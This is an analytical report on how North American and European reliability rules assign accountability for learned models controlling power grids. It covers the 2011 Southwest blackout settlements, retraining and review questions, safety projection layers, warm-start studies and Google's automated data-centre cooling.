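If a learned model passes its tests and later disconnects the wrong power station, someone has to find out why, fix the problem and perhaps pay a penalty. North American reliability rules already assign most of these duties for automatic controls, whether or not a person approved the action. The duties fall on organisations that NERC registers by function, such as generator owner or reliability coordinator. When the current standard for remedial action schemes came up for approval, FERC (2017) counted 930 generator owners, 328 transmission owners and 15 reliability coordinators in the United States, with some organisations counted more than once.

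Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, NERC can enforce an approved reliability standard subject to FERC's oversight, or FERC can enforce it independently (FERC, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*, 2017). The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the company or agency, because a relay can't violate a standard and the operator on shift is not a registered organisation.

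### Following one automatic action

If a remedial action scheme (RAS) trips two generating units after a line fault when one would have been enough, its owner is the first to answer under PRC-012-2, NERC's standard for these schemes. When a transmission company owns the controllers and a generating company owns another part of the scheme, both have an owner's duties.

The reliability coordinator approved the scheme before it went into service. The coordinator may have invited others to join the review, but they had no authority to decide. The owners now have to analyse the false trip, report any deficiency to the coordinator and correct it.

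NERC can enforce each of these duties separately. A coordinator that reviews a scheme late violates the standard, as does a planning coordinator that skips the five-year evaluation. But the false trip is not itself a violation of PRC-012-2. NERC grades failures of process, so an analysis up to ten days late is a lower-severity violation, and one more than 30 days late is severe. An owner that did the studies and analysed the event promptly might pay no penalty under this standard, even if its scheme had cut power to a city.

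This is less lenient than it looks, because other standards require organisations to meet the N-1 criterion. It also encourages owners to be honest. If every false trip brought a fine, owners might set their schemes to act less readily or argue that each trip had been correct.

### The authority of the person on shift

Operators have their own authority, although their employers pay the fines. NERC requires balancing authorities, transmission operators and reliability coordinators to staff their real-time desks with people who have passed its certification exam. These organisations must act to keep the grid reliable, even if that means disconnecting customers, and their operators must be able to do so without waiting for a manager. Organisations that receive an operator's instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe, illegal or likely to damage equipment.

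In July 1977, an operator at Consolidated Edison in New York delayed disconnecting customers as the company's lines failed one after another, and the whole system collapsed. After the 2003 blackout, the official inquiry recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they disconnect customers under approved guidelines. The certification rule doesn't require an operator to approve every action, so a learned model could control equipment in a fully staffed control room without violating it. The operator would still need a way to overrule the model.

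### What customers can recover

Penalties don't compensate the people who lost power. Customers seeking compensation usually have to rely on the utility's tariff, which sets the regulated terms of service. American tariffs commonly exclude liability for ordinary negligence, so customers have to prove gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. FERC has accepted similar limits for regional grid operators, including PJM and MISO. In Texas, where dispatch is most automatic, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits for damages.

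The usual argument for these limits is that a blackout can cost customers far more than a utility earns from them, and the utility would have to recover any damages through everyone's rates. Claims can still succeed despite the limits. A New York grocery company won damages for the 1977 blackout because a jury found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent. But a tenant who fell on a dark staircase in the same blackout lost his case because his landlord, rather than the tenant, was the utility's customer for the staircase lighting.

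Gross negligence depends on how people behaved, so a utility that connected an untested model to its circuit breakers might well be liable. If the utility tested the model thoroughly and it still made a strange mistake, customers would probably recover nothing, as is usual when a carefully tested relay fails.

### The blackout of 8 September 2011

In one instructive American case, several automatic controls acted and operators did very little. On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona towards San Diego tripped during maintenance work. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico's Baja California had lost power. FERC and NERC (2012) investigated jointly and found that the grid had not been in a secure N-1 state. The same line had tripped that July without causing a cascade.

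When the line failed, its power moved to lower-voltage networks to the north, including one that belonged to the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in the California desert. Mirheydar (2012), in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*, lists automatic load shedding, a RAS and a separation scheme among the actions that followed. Ordinary relays also played a large part:

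| Automatic control | What it did | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overload relays on two Imperial transformers | Disconnected both transformers | The settings left operators too little time to relieve the overload |
| RAS on the S-Line, a link between Imperial and San Diego | Acted during the cascade | The reliability coordinator was unaware of its impact |
| Separation scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station | Cut San Diego off from the network to the north | The operating limits did not take account of it |

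Operators could load a transformer to 110 per cent of its normal rating in an emergency, and the relays were set to disconnect it at 127 per cent. Each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining equipment. Shortly before the blackout, five lines south of San Onofre carried all the power flowing into San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico. Their overload triggered the separation scheme, which led to the loss of the nuclear units and the complete blackout of San Diego and Baja California.

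The separation scheme seems to have worked as intended. The inquiry criticised organisations for not studying or coordinating the effects of such schemes in plausible contingencies, which made the limits on two major routes invalid that day. An operator who kept the flow below the official limit could still have been one failure away from a cascade. The reliability coordinator issued no directives during the 11 minutes, and the local operators took only limited action.

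No specific standard for reviewing these schemes was in force, though one might have helped. NERC had proposed one years earlier, but in 2007 FERC neither approved nor rejected it because the proposal relied on regional procedures that NERC had not filed. FERC approved its replacement, PRC-012-2, in 2017 and gave the industry about three more years to comply.

### Who paid

FERC's enforcement staff reached settlements with six organisations between July 2014 and May 2015:

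| Organisation | Part in the events | Civil penalty | Portion paid in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | Owned the line that failed first | $3.25 million | $2 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District | Owned the overloaded transformers | $12 million | $3 million |
| Southern California Edison | Ran the network north of San Diego | Under $1 million | Under $1 million |
| Western Area Power Administration | Ran federal lines in the region | None | None |
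| California ISO | Operated most of California's grid | $6 million | $2 million |
| WECC | Was the reliability coordinator | $16 million | $3 million |

Most of the violations concerned planning and awareness. According to the National Law Review, Arizona Public Service had not made a separate day-ahead study for 8 September or coordinated its studies with its neighbours. *FERC Approves Settlement in 2011 Southwest Blackout Case* reports that the settlement with Imperial covered ten requirements of four operations and planning standards. Imperial's penalty included $9 million for reliability improvements, and FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) divided the cash portion equally between the U.S. Treasury and NERC. FERC approved the California ISO's settlement that November.

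The four penalties other than WECC's totaled more than $21 million (FERC, 2015). Three of these add up to $21.25 million, so the fourth, Southern California Edison's, must have been small. With WECC's penalty, the total is more than $37 million, or about $14 for each customer who lost power. A little over a quarter of that was cash, and the rest paid for improvements such as a large battery and additional operators for the reliability coordinator.

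Outside review now relies on reliability coordinators, and WECC's case raises doubts about that reliance. FERC's staff and NERC concluded that WECC, then the coordinator, was unaware of the impact of the S-Line and San Onofre schemes. WECC neither admitted nor denied violating the standards, and a separate company, Peak Reliability, took over as coordinator.

In its settlement, the Western Area Power Administration agreed to send compliance reports twice a year but paid no penalty (Energy Policy Update, 2014). Three months earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled that section 215 does not allow financial penalties against federal agencies such as Western. The ruling also applies to the Bonneville Power Administration, which now arms some of its remedial action schemes automatically. If a mistake in Bonneville's software caused a blackout, regulators could require corrections but could not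 fine the agency.

In these settlements, the organisations answered for their studies, their limits and their failure to know what the automatic schemes would do. None of the settlements depended on showing that a person had approved a relay's action.

### Would a learned model need outside review?

Whether PRC-012-2 applies to a learned model depends on what the model does. NERC defines a RAS as a scheme that detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically takes corrective action. The definition also has a list of exclusions, which FERC reproduces in full. Applied to learned controls on the main transmission grid, it gives uneven results:

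| What a learned model might do | Is it a RAS? |
|---|---|
| Trip generators after a chosen line fails | Probably |
| Adjust generators every few seconds, as AGC does | No |
| Adjust voltage settings at power stations, as in Jiangsu | Probably not, because generator controls are excluded |
| Damp power swings through a direct-current line | No |
| Switch reactors to regulate voltage, where operators would otherwise do it by hand | No |
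| Carry out a switching sequence that an operator starts | No |

These exclusions make sense for conventional controls, which engineers understand well and some of which other standards cover. But the exclusions depend on what a control does, regardless of how its rule was developed. A learned model that took over voltage regulation could therefore avoid the four-month review that a simple rule for tripping a generator has to pass.

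The last row poses a special problem for operator approval. If a model proposes 20 switching steps and an operator starts the sequence with one click, the sequence is not a RAS, even if the operator had no time to check all the steps. The word "predetermined" is also hard to apply to learned models. An engineer can list the faults that trigger a conventional scheme, but a learned model may respond to combinations of measurements that nobody chose in advance. A lawyer could argue that such a model falls outside the definition, although a regulator would have good reason to disagree.

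### Retraining an approved control

Suppose a learned scheme does count as a RAS, the reliability coordinator approves it, and a year later the owner retrains it on new data. Under NERC's definition, an owner needs new approval to change a scheme's logic "beyond correcting existing errors". An owner can change an arming threshold without approval. Retraining resembles both kinds of change because it alters only stored numbers, as a new threshold does, but those numbers determine everything the model does.

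If retraining counts as a change of logic, a review that takes the full four months limits the owner to about three new versions a year. That is probably enough for a scheme that guards against line faults, but not for a model that has to keep up with new solar farms every month. If retraining counts as a change of settings, the owner could install 60 monthly versions between one five-year evaluation and the next. An owner that retrains after a false trip could also invoke the exception for correcting errors, even though the new version may behave differently in cases that the old one handled well.

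A practical compromise would be to approve a procedure for retraining as well as the model. The owner would have to run a fixed set of tests on every new version and compare its decisions with those of the old one. If the decisions differed in more than an agreed share of cases, or in any case on a list of critical ones, the coordinator would review the new version.

The standard's questions about a real event also need some adaptation. The owner has to establish whether the scheme "responded as designed", which for a conventional scheme means comparing its action with the logic that engineers wrote. A learned model trivially responds as designed whenever it computes its output correctly, even if it trips the wrong unit. The standard's other questions work better because they concern the action's effect on the grid rather than the scheme's design.

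### The vendor and the records

Most grid companies would buy a learned model or develop it with a supplier. Selling the model does not require the supplier to register with NERC, so the owner remains responsible for it, as with protective relays. PacifiCorp handled this responsibility at Jim Bridger by having its engineers work beside the supplier's until they could analyse the scheme themselves. A buyer of a learned model may have less to study, especially if the supplier treats the training data and fitted parameters as trade secrets.

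The contract therefore has to cover some of what the standard does not. An owner has 120 days to analyse a false trip and needs the vendor's help within that time, so it should secure a written right to that help before the model goes into service. The owner can also ask the vendor to cover its losses, but software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at about the value of the contract. Under a $2 million cap, the vendor would pay at most a sixth of a penalty as large as the one Imperial agreed to.

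A vendor can also change a model without its customer noticing. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that an update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing the baseline that utilities keep under CIP-010, NERC's security standard for managing changes to computer systems. The baseline records items such as operating systems, installed software and security patches. If a utility uses a model that runs on the vendor's servers, the model's answers can change while everything in the utility's baseline stays the same. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on these rules, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this one is easy to confirm by comparing what the baseline records with how such a tool works.

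To reconstruct a learned model's decision, an investigator would need at least:

- the measurements the model received, with accurate time stamps
- the exact version of the model and of the software around it
- its output, including any random number used to choose it
- the result of any supervisory check, and the command that finally reached the equipment
- what the operator saw and did.

These records would take little storage. A model that reads 10,000 measurements every five minutes, at eight bytes each, takes in about 8.4 gigabytes of data a year, which fits on a phone. With the records, engineers could rerun the same version of the model on the same data, then change one measurement and see whether the decision changes. They can't do that with an operator, whose memory of a stressful event may be poor. A rerun shows what led to the decision, although it may not explain why training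 produced a model that behaves that way.

PRC-012-2 requires owners to keep evidence of compliance since their last audit, and audits typically take place every three years. But that evidence consists of documents such as test reports and correspondence, and an owner could keep all of it while overwriting an old version of the model. Regulators may need that old version much later. For example, the first settlement over the 2011 blackout came almost three years after the event.

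NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning is guidance, so it can't impose duties on anyone, and it leaves open how vendors, owners and operators should divide the risk. For example, it does not determine who pays for a mistake in active control if the vendor trained the model badly, the owner installed it in the wrong place and an operator ignored a warning.

### Europe regulates the supplier too

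The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both the company that supplies an AI system and the company that uses it. The act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system on the market before then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives companies some incentive to install early.

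It isn't obvious which grid controls are safety components. The act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned scheme that trips a generator to prevent a collapse fits this description well. A learned version of AGC is harder to classify, because the grid needs AGC every day. The act does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so the Jim Bridger scheme would probably be exempt however many generators it could disconnect.

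For high-risk systems, the supplier must manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. For grid systems, the supplier can generally assess its own compliance. The user must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is long enough for a 120-day analysis but too short for an investigation like the one into the 2011 blackout.

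For human oversight, the act requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They do not have to approve every action, so automatic action with a working override can meet these requirements. A model that acts in 20 milliseconds has a harder time meeting them, because an operator could switch it off beforehand but could not stop a particular trip.

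The act also deals with retraining more directly than PRC-012-2. If a supplier describes planned changes in its original assessment, a model that keeps learning within the limits of those changes does not need a new assessment. Serious violations of the duties for high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Suppliers will also face claims from individuals. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, into national law. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but a factory that lost a day's production would need another legal basis for its claim.

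### New York asks for an inventory

American regulators have mostly looked at AI on the grid in other ways. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports that they had 60 days to respond and also had to disclose their policies and procedures. The commission plans to compare these with accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its concerns include made-up answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

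New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and state whether each model is generative AI or classical machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Most of the uses that utilities and regulators have mentioned so far are advisory, such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of trees near power lines.

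The commission defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. Read literally, this definition could include a remedial action scheme or dispatch software, neither of which needs machine learning. But the inventory may miss some of the most important software, because the order is addressed to utilities and the New York Independent System Operator dispatches the state's power stations under federally regulated tariffs. The order does not limit what a model may do. Its main use will be to show regulators where learned models already affect equipment, if utilities report how much authority each model has as well as its type.

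The main recent federal actions concern AI as a customer of the grid. In July 2026, FERC told NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC submitted a proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Neither FERC nor NERC appears to have adopted a standard specifically for learned models that control the grid.

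### Are the existing rules enough?

People who think the existing general rules are enough can point to the 2011 settlements. FERC and NERC had no approved standard for reviewing remedial action schemes, yet they found violations at organisations that had failed to study what automatic controls would do. The same general duties would apply to a company that installed a learned model without understanding its effect on the grid. Rules that name no technology also last longer. A standard that NERC wrote for neural networks in 2015 would probably not have covered today's language models.

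The argument that the rules leave a gap is stronger for the period before an accident than for the period after. General duties let regulators penalise a company for poor preparation, but they don't guarantee that an outsider reviews a learned voltage controller before it goes into service, or settle whether retraining cancels an earlier approval. The general duties were in force when the 2011 blackout happened, and NERC still considered it worth having a standard for reviewing schemes in advance.

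Data centres show how regulators respond once they recognise a gap in accountability. A data centre's equipment can automatically switch it to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. If many do so at once, the grid suddenly loses a large block of demand that no grid operator disconnected. NERC responded by proposing to register the organisations responsible. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) describes an August version of the proposal, which has separate categories for the owner and the operator of a computing load.

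NERC could also cover retraining by adding it to the list of changes that need approval. Regulating the companies that supply the models would be harder. Section 215 gives FERC authority over the users, owners and operators of the main transmission grid. A data centre is a user, but a company that only sells a model to a utility is none of the three, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to place duties on it directly.

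## Can learned models meet the criteria that earned earlier automation its authority?

No standard lists the conditions that a control must meet before it may act without approval. Utilities, operators and regulators decided this separately for each control. But eight criteria recur in their decisions, and learned models can be judged by the same list:

- Need for speed: the control has to act before a person could approve the action.
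- Bounded action: fixed limits cap how much it can do at once.
- Inspectable logic: an engineer can read the rule and predict what it will do.
- Tolerance of component failure: one broken sensor or computer does not cause a wrong action.
- Staged testing: the control goes through simulation, trials and limited operation before full use.
- Measure of performance: people can tell from a number whether it is working.
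- Safe fallback: the grid stays secure when the control switches off.
- Named owner: a known organisation has to explain and correct its mistakes.

### What the earlier controls met

None of the four main controls met every criterion in full:

| Criterion | AGC | SCED | RAS | Damping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | No: people could do the job with more staff | No: PJM's dispatchers still approve solutions | Usually: some must act within a tenth of a second | Yes: the push reverses every second or two |
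| Bounded action | Yes: limits on each unit's range and speed | Mostly: plant limits apply, but a bad run can move thousands of megawatts | Yes: a preset choice of units to trip | Yes: 125 MW on the Pacific DC Intertie |
| Inspectable logic | Yes: one short formula | Yes: a public objective and listed constraints | Yes, though some tables are very long | Mostly: a short rule, with some fitted settings in Italy |
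| Component failure | Partly: backup meters help, but frozen readings misled a controller in 2019 | Partly: a timer catches a missing solution but not a wrong one | Yes: voting and duplicate systems | Yes: spare sensors and a watchdog circuit |
| Staged testing | Partly: it spread gradually alongside manual control | Partly: early schedules went out by telephone | Yes: simulation, then a trial beside the old scheme | Yes: simulation, open-loop trials, then limited output |
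| Measure of performance | Yes: ACE and the scores based on it | Yes: cost and prices | Partly: few events to judge it by | Partly: nobody knows how a swing would have gone without it |
| Safe fallback | Yes: governors and telephone orders | Mostly: earlier or emergency base points | Yes: reduced plant output | Yes: the grid loses only the added damping |
| Named owner | Balancing authority | Grid operator | The scheme's owner | The grid company |

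AGC and SCED gained authority even though people had time to do the work themselves or approve it. The damping controller on the Pacific DC Intertie met nearly all the criteria but probably never entered routine service. So meeting the criteria is not enough; a company also needs a reason to want the control. *Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for FERC's staff, presents a RAS as a way to use a line's full capacity instead of reserving some for contingencies. Jim Bridger's owners gained at least 900 megawatts of output this way.

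Control-room staff apply a similar test. Cassiadoro and colleagues list six things a new tool needs before staff will accept it. It must solve a real problem, accurately and without ambiguity, and present a clear message. Someone must be able to maintain it around the clock, and users must be able to take manual control if it malfunctions. The list does not include speed or readable logic, although the same report cites the "black box" nature of AI as one reason companies have not deployed it.

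### How a learned model compares

A learned model can easily meet some of these criteria. Existing measures of performance, such as ACE or the number of voltage violations, often apply to it. Control can return to the conventional system it replaced, provided the company keeps that system working. Its owner has the same duties as the owner of any other automatic control. Some learned models, such as the Chinese voltage controllers that act every five minutes, do not meet a need for speed, but AGC was made automatic without such a need.

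Bounding a learned model's actions is easy when the limit applies to one number. If a generator can produce at most 500 megawatts, a line of code can cut any higher command to 500. Limits on the flow in a power line are harder to enforce because they depend on several commands at once. Rules about time are also harder. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from local grids. A transformer may change its voltage setting only a limited number of times a day, and some capacitors can operate only in a certain time window because a person has to switch them by hand.

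A model trained by reinforcement learning does not follow operating rules unless developers build them in. Developers can subtract points when the model breaks a rule, which discourages the action but does not prevent it, or they can remove forbidden actions from the model's choices. Yang and colleagues, who include engineers from State Grid's Zhejiang company, propose that a language model read the written rules and schedule the transformer and capacitors a day ahead. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, would then adjust solar inverters during the day. Yang and colleagues also warn that, in unfamiliar situations, reinforcement learning can produce commands that cannot be carried out.

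Two-out-of-three voting, the usual remedy for component failure, only partly protects a neural network. It protects against a memory fault in one copy, but if the network responds wrongly to an unusual pattern of voltages, all three copies make the same mistake, just as identical controllers share a wrong setting. A company could train three different networks, though they may share mistakes if they all learn from the same simulator. A power-flow calculation would be a more independent check, as long as it does not rely on the same faulty meter as the networks.

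Learned models could in principle be tested in stages, and the route Terna followed in Italy would suit them well. The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that realistic records of adverse conditions are scarce, especially the protection data needed to model remedial action schemes.

Retraining also invalidates some of the earlier testing, because a retrained network may mishandle cases it used to get right. The owner therefore has to repeat the old tests, and the reviewer has grounds to ask for a new approval. Training can be quick enough that an owner could produce new versions far faster than anyone could review them. Shi and colleagues, for example, trained voltage agents for a simulated 200-bus grid in about 25 minutes on a standard computer.

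Neural networks most clearly fail the criterion of inspectable logic. Several designs are meant to get around this by leaving the final decision, or the part that affects safety, to logic that engineers can read.

### Correcting an unsafe command

One such design checks every command against a model of the grid before equipment receives it. It can reject an unsafe command or replace it with the nearest safe one, a step called projection.

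Suppose demand is about to rise by 150 megawatts, and a learned controller proposes raising plant A by 100 megawatts and plant B by 50. A line near the plants can carry 500 megawatts and is carrying 440. Of any extra output, 80 per cent from A and 20 per cent from B would travel over it. If A rises by a megawatts and B by b, then:

flow on the line = 440 + 0.8a + 0.2b

The proposed command would give 440 + 80 + 10, or 530 megawatts, which is an overload. A simple veto would leave both plants where they are. That protects the line, but other plants then have to find the 150 megawatts. Projection instead looks for the values of a and b that minimise

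(a − 100)² + (b − 50)²

subject to a + b = 150 and a flow of no more than 500. Because b = 150 − a, the flow is 470 + 0.6a, so a can be at most 50. The corrected command raises A by 50 megawatts and B by 100. It meets the demand and loads the line to exactly 500.

The correction doesn't require knowing how the network chose its command, but it does depend on an accurate grid model. If 90 per cent of A's extra output really travels over the line, the corrected command produces a flow of 440 + 45 + 20, or 505 megawatts. With a safety margin that sets the target at 490 megawatts, the projection raises A by about 33 megawatts and B by about 117, and the true flow is only about 493. On a real grid, the calculation would also have to include the flow after each contingency, as SCED does.

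Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested the veto in a small simulation study. Before each action, the software simulated one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit, it did nothing instead. On a 14-bus grid that had just lost a line, the averages over 20 runs were:

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Vetoes per run |
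|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learned policy, no check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Simple learned policy with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check tripled the simple policy's survival but did not keep the lines within their limits, probably because doing nothing cannot relieve an overload that an outage has already caused. The two-level policy chose from a preset list of switching actions and rarely needed correcting. On a 118-bus grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the simple policy with no check, so that test can't show that the check prevented any failures.

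A correction can also hide a badly trained controller. If projection repairs every unsafe command during training, training does little to teach the network the limits, and its raw commands will be dangerous if the projection ever fails. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) calls this "projection dependence". Its proposed method relies on projection at first, then gradually shifts to having the network keep its own commands within limits.

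Checking each controller separately is not enough when many act at once. *Physics-informed distributed reinforcement learning for privacy-aware voltage regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) studies household batteries that each respond to their own smart meter. If 100 batteries each see low voltage and supply 3 kilowatts, the neighbourhood gets 300 kilowatts when it may need only 200. The paper adds a coordination step in which neighbouring meters exchange a little information and scale down their actions, in this example by a third. In simulation, the whole method reduced voltage violations by about 80 per cent, so another control would still be needed for the rest.

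### Giving a solver a better start

A learned model can also help a conventional optimisation without supplying the final answer. To find the cheapest generator outputs under the full alternating-current equations, a solver starts with a guess and improves it over many iterations until it meets every limit. A learned model can supply that first guess. If the guess is poor, the solver takes longer or fails to finish, but it still rejects any answer that fails its check of the limits.

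Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GridSFM*, trained one model on 54 grids and then adapted it to individual grids with 100 solved examples each. They compared its guesses with a "flat" start, which sets every voltage to its nominal value, on 100 test cases per grid:

| Size of grid | Iterations to finish 90% of cases, flat start | With learned start | Median speed-up in iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
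| 500 buses | 101 | 68 | 1.3 times |
| 2,000 buses (synthetic Texas) | 422 | 103 | 7.6 times |
| 6,470 buses | 233 | 340 | None |
| 10,000 buses | 295 | 87 | 3.3 times |

Initial training took about a week on eight Nvidia Blackwell processors. Adapting the model to either of the two largest grids, which were not in the initial training data, took less than 80 minutes on one processor. Without this adaptation, the model performed poorly on both grids, and on the 10,000-bus grid the solver failed to finish any of the 100 cases within 600 iterations.

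GridSFM's raw answer can also be projected, which means the solver finds the nearest point to it that meets every limit. On the 10,000-bus grid, this took at most 45 iterations in 90 per cent of cases, and the result typically cost 0.57 per cent more than the best solution. That is about $5 million a year for a grid that spends $100,000 an hour on generation.

Projecting a neural network's raw answer onto the nearest safe operating point is complicated under the full equations because the safe points can form separate regions. The network's output changes smoothly with demand, so it must pass through unsafe points to move from one region to another. Near the middle, a tiny change in the raw answer could send the projection to a different region. Bhan and colleagues prove that there is only one nearest safe point if the raw answer is close enough to the best solution. How close it must be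 depends on the best solution itself, which an operator doesn't know in advance. In their tests, every projection from an adapted model succeeded.

An independent test was less encouraging. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) evaluated the version of GridSFM that Microsoft released on synthetic grids for Texas and South Carolina. After training on 100 Texas examples, the model's answers were typically within 0.44 per cent of the lowest cost. But 24 per cent of them overloaded a line, and the power flowing in and out of the worst connection point typically differed by 89 megawatts. In South Carolina, every answer overloaded at least one line, even after training on 1,000 examples.

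Starting from the model's predictions made the solver 1.55 times as fast in South Carolina and 1.12 times as fast in Texas, though the Texas difference could have been chance. Starting from the simplified linear equations, with no machine learning, did about as well, at 1.48 and 1.17 times. When the model had not been trained on the South Carolina grid, its predictions made the solver almost four times slower. Bhan and colleagues describe a redesigned model and a different way of adapting it, so the two tests may not cover the same version.

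*WARP* (Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose, 2026) argues that earlier studies exaggerated the gains from learned starting points by comparing them with a flat start. Common solvers start by default halfway between each variable's limits, which suits them better. These solvers work best when they start well inside the limits and approach them gradually. The best solution usually lies against some of the limits, so a solver that starts there can get stuck. On a 118-bus grid, the solver needed an average of 22.6 iterations from its default start and 23.7 from the correct operating point.

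The solver also tracks how strongly each limit affects the cost, using values much like the shadow prices in dispatch. When Suri and colleagues also supplied the correct values for these and for the solver's other internal settings, the average dropped to 3.3 iterations. When their learned model predicted the whole set, the solver needed 5.4 iterations, a 76 per cent reduction. The result is impressive but covers 50 test cases on one small grid.

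*Not All Warm Starts Help* (Taheri and Molzahn, 2026) reports a compatible result on grids of up to 30,000 buses. The researchers solved each problem once, then restarted the solver with all or part of the solution. Restarting with the complete solution typically cut solving time by 48 per cent. Of the 14 restarts that combined part of the operating point with the solver's matching internal values, 12 typically slowed the solver down. Starts from the simplified equations lost their statistically clear advantage once the researchers counted the time needed to calculate them. A fair test of a learned start should also include the time the model takes to produce it.

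### Learning when to arm a fixed scheme

Learned models could also set the arming levels of a remedial action scheme while its logic stays fixed. The model would run before a fault, when there is time to check the result, and the scheme could still trip only the units its engineers had selected.

In *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization* (2019), Fan, Barrett and colleagues tried this on the Jim Bridger scheme, using data from PacifiCorp and Idaho Power. The scheme had begun with conservative settings, some carried over from its predecessor. Better settings could avoid unnecessary trips and allow more power on the lines, a benefit PacifiCorp had estimated at several hundred thousand dollars a year.

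The researchers, mostly at PNNL, built the training data in stages:

1. They reduced a year of half-hourly measurements, 17,520 in all, to 365 representative conditions.
2. They generated 11,670 versions of a model of the western grid and found a close match for 295 of the conditions.
3. Starting from each match, they raised the flow on the lines in steps of 20 megawatts, creating a series of increasingly stressed cases.
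4. They simulated faults to find the point at which the grid no longer met WECC's voltage rules.

Only 116 of the 295 series were usable, because the others failed to start properly in the simulator. Some failed because of inaccurate or outdated equipment models. With so little data, ordinary linear regression predicted the settings better than a neural network did. Regression also produces coefficients that an engineer can read and question. The scheme already calculates its arming levels from such coefficients, so the learned values would fit into the existing logic.

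A wrong arming level can still do great harm. If the plant is sending out 2,000 megawatts and the correct level is 1,600, the scheme should disconnect 400. If the model sets the level at 2,050, the scheme does nothing and the whole plant may fall out of step with the grid. If it sets the level at 1,200, the scheme disconnects too much. Engineers could limit the first error by using their own studies to set a ceiling on the level. With a ceiling of 1,650, the scheme would still disconnect at least 350 megawatts, which in practice means tripping a whole unit. But a low ceiling also removes much of the model's benefit, which comes from raising levels that are too cautious.

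Testing was also an obstacle because PacifiCorp had no separate scheme on which to try new settings with live data, so the project had to validate them in simulation. According to PNNL's *TRAST accomplishments*, the laboratory demonstrated the tool with both companies and received a patent in June 2021. It is unclear whether either company used the learned settings in service. If one did, NERC's exemption for threshold changes might let that company retrain the model without a new outside review, although the exemption may not cover changes to the coefficients.

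### Google's data-centre cooling

Outside the grid, Google has moved a learned model from advice to direct control. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

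The operators had asked for automatic control. They had learned from the system's recommendations, for example to spread the cooling over more machines, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The system acts only every five minutes, so operators could still have approved each action. Google automated the task for much the same reason that utilities adopted AGC, to save people from a repetitive job.

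Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination that should use least while meeting the safety constraints. Gasparik and colleagues mention eight safeguards, including these:

- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
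- It checks the chosen action against limits that the operators have set.
- The data centre's local control system checks the action again, against its own limits.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules take over.

Google also confined the system to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, and accepted smaller savings. The system therefore meets most of the eight criteria, but not the need for speed or readable logic in the network itself. The local limits and fallback rules are readable, and they work even if the connection to Google's cloud fails.

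Energy savings against a historical baseline rose from about 12 per cent when direct control began to about 30 per cent after nine months. Google attributed the improvement to more data. Weather may explain part of it, because cooling takes less energy in winter and one operator praised the system for exploiting cold conditions. The company did not report how many actions were rejected or how often operators took over.

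Google planned to widen the limits as the technology matured and saw uses for it in other industries. In 2022 Google and DeepMind reported live trials of a related system at two other commercial facilities, with savings of about 9 and 13 per cent.

A cooling plant is a more forgiving place for such a system than a grid:

| | Cooling plant | Transmission grid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct an error | Usually minutes, because water and air warm up gradually | Sometimes seconds or less |
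| Reach of a mistake | One site | Possibly several countries |
| Who gains and who bears the risk | Mostly the same company | Often different companies and their customers |
| Effect of an action | Mostly local and easy to measure | Depends on equipment that other companies own |
| Fallback | Local rules can run the whole plant | Depends on the control, and may require lower flows |

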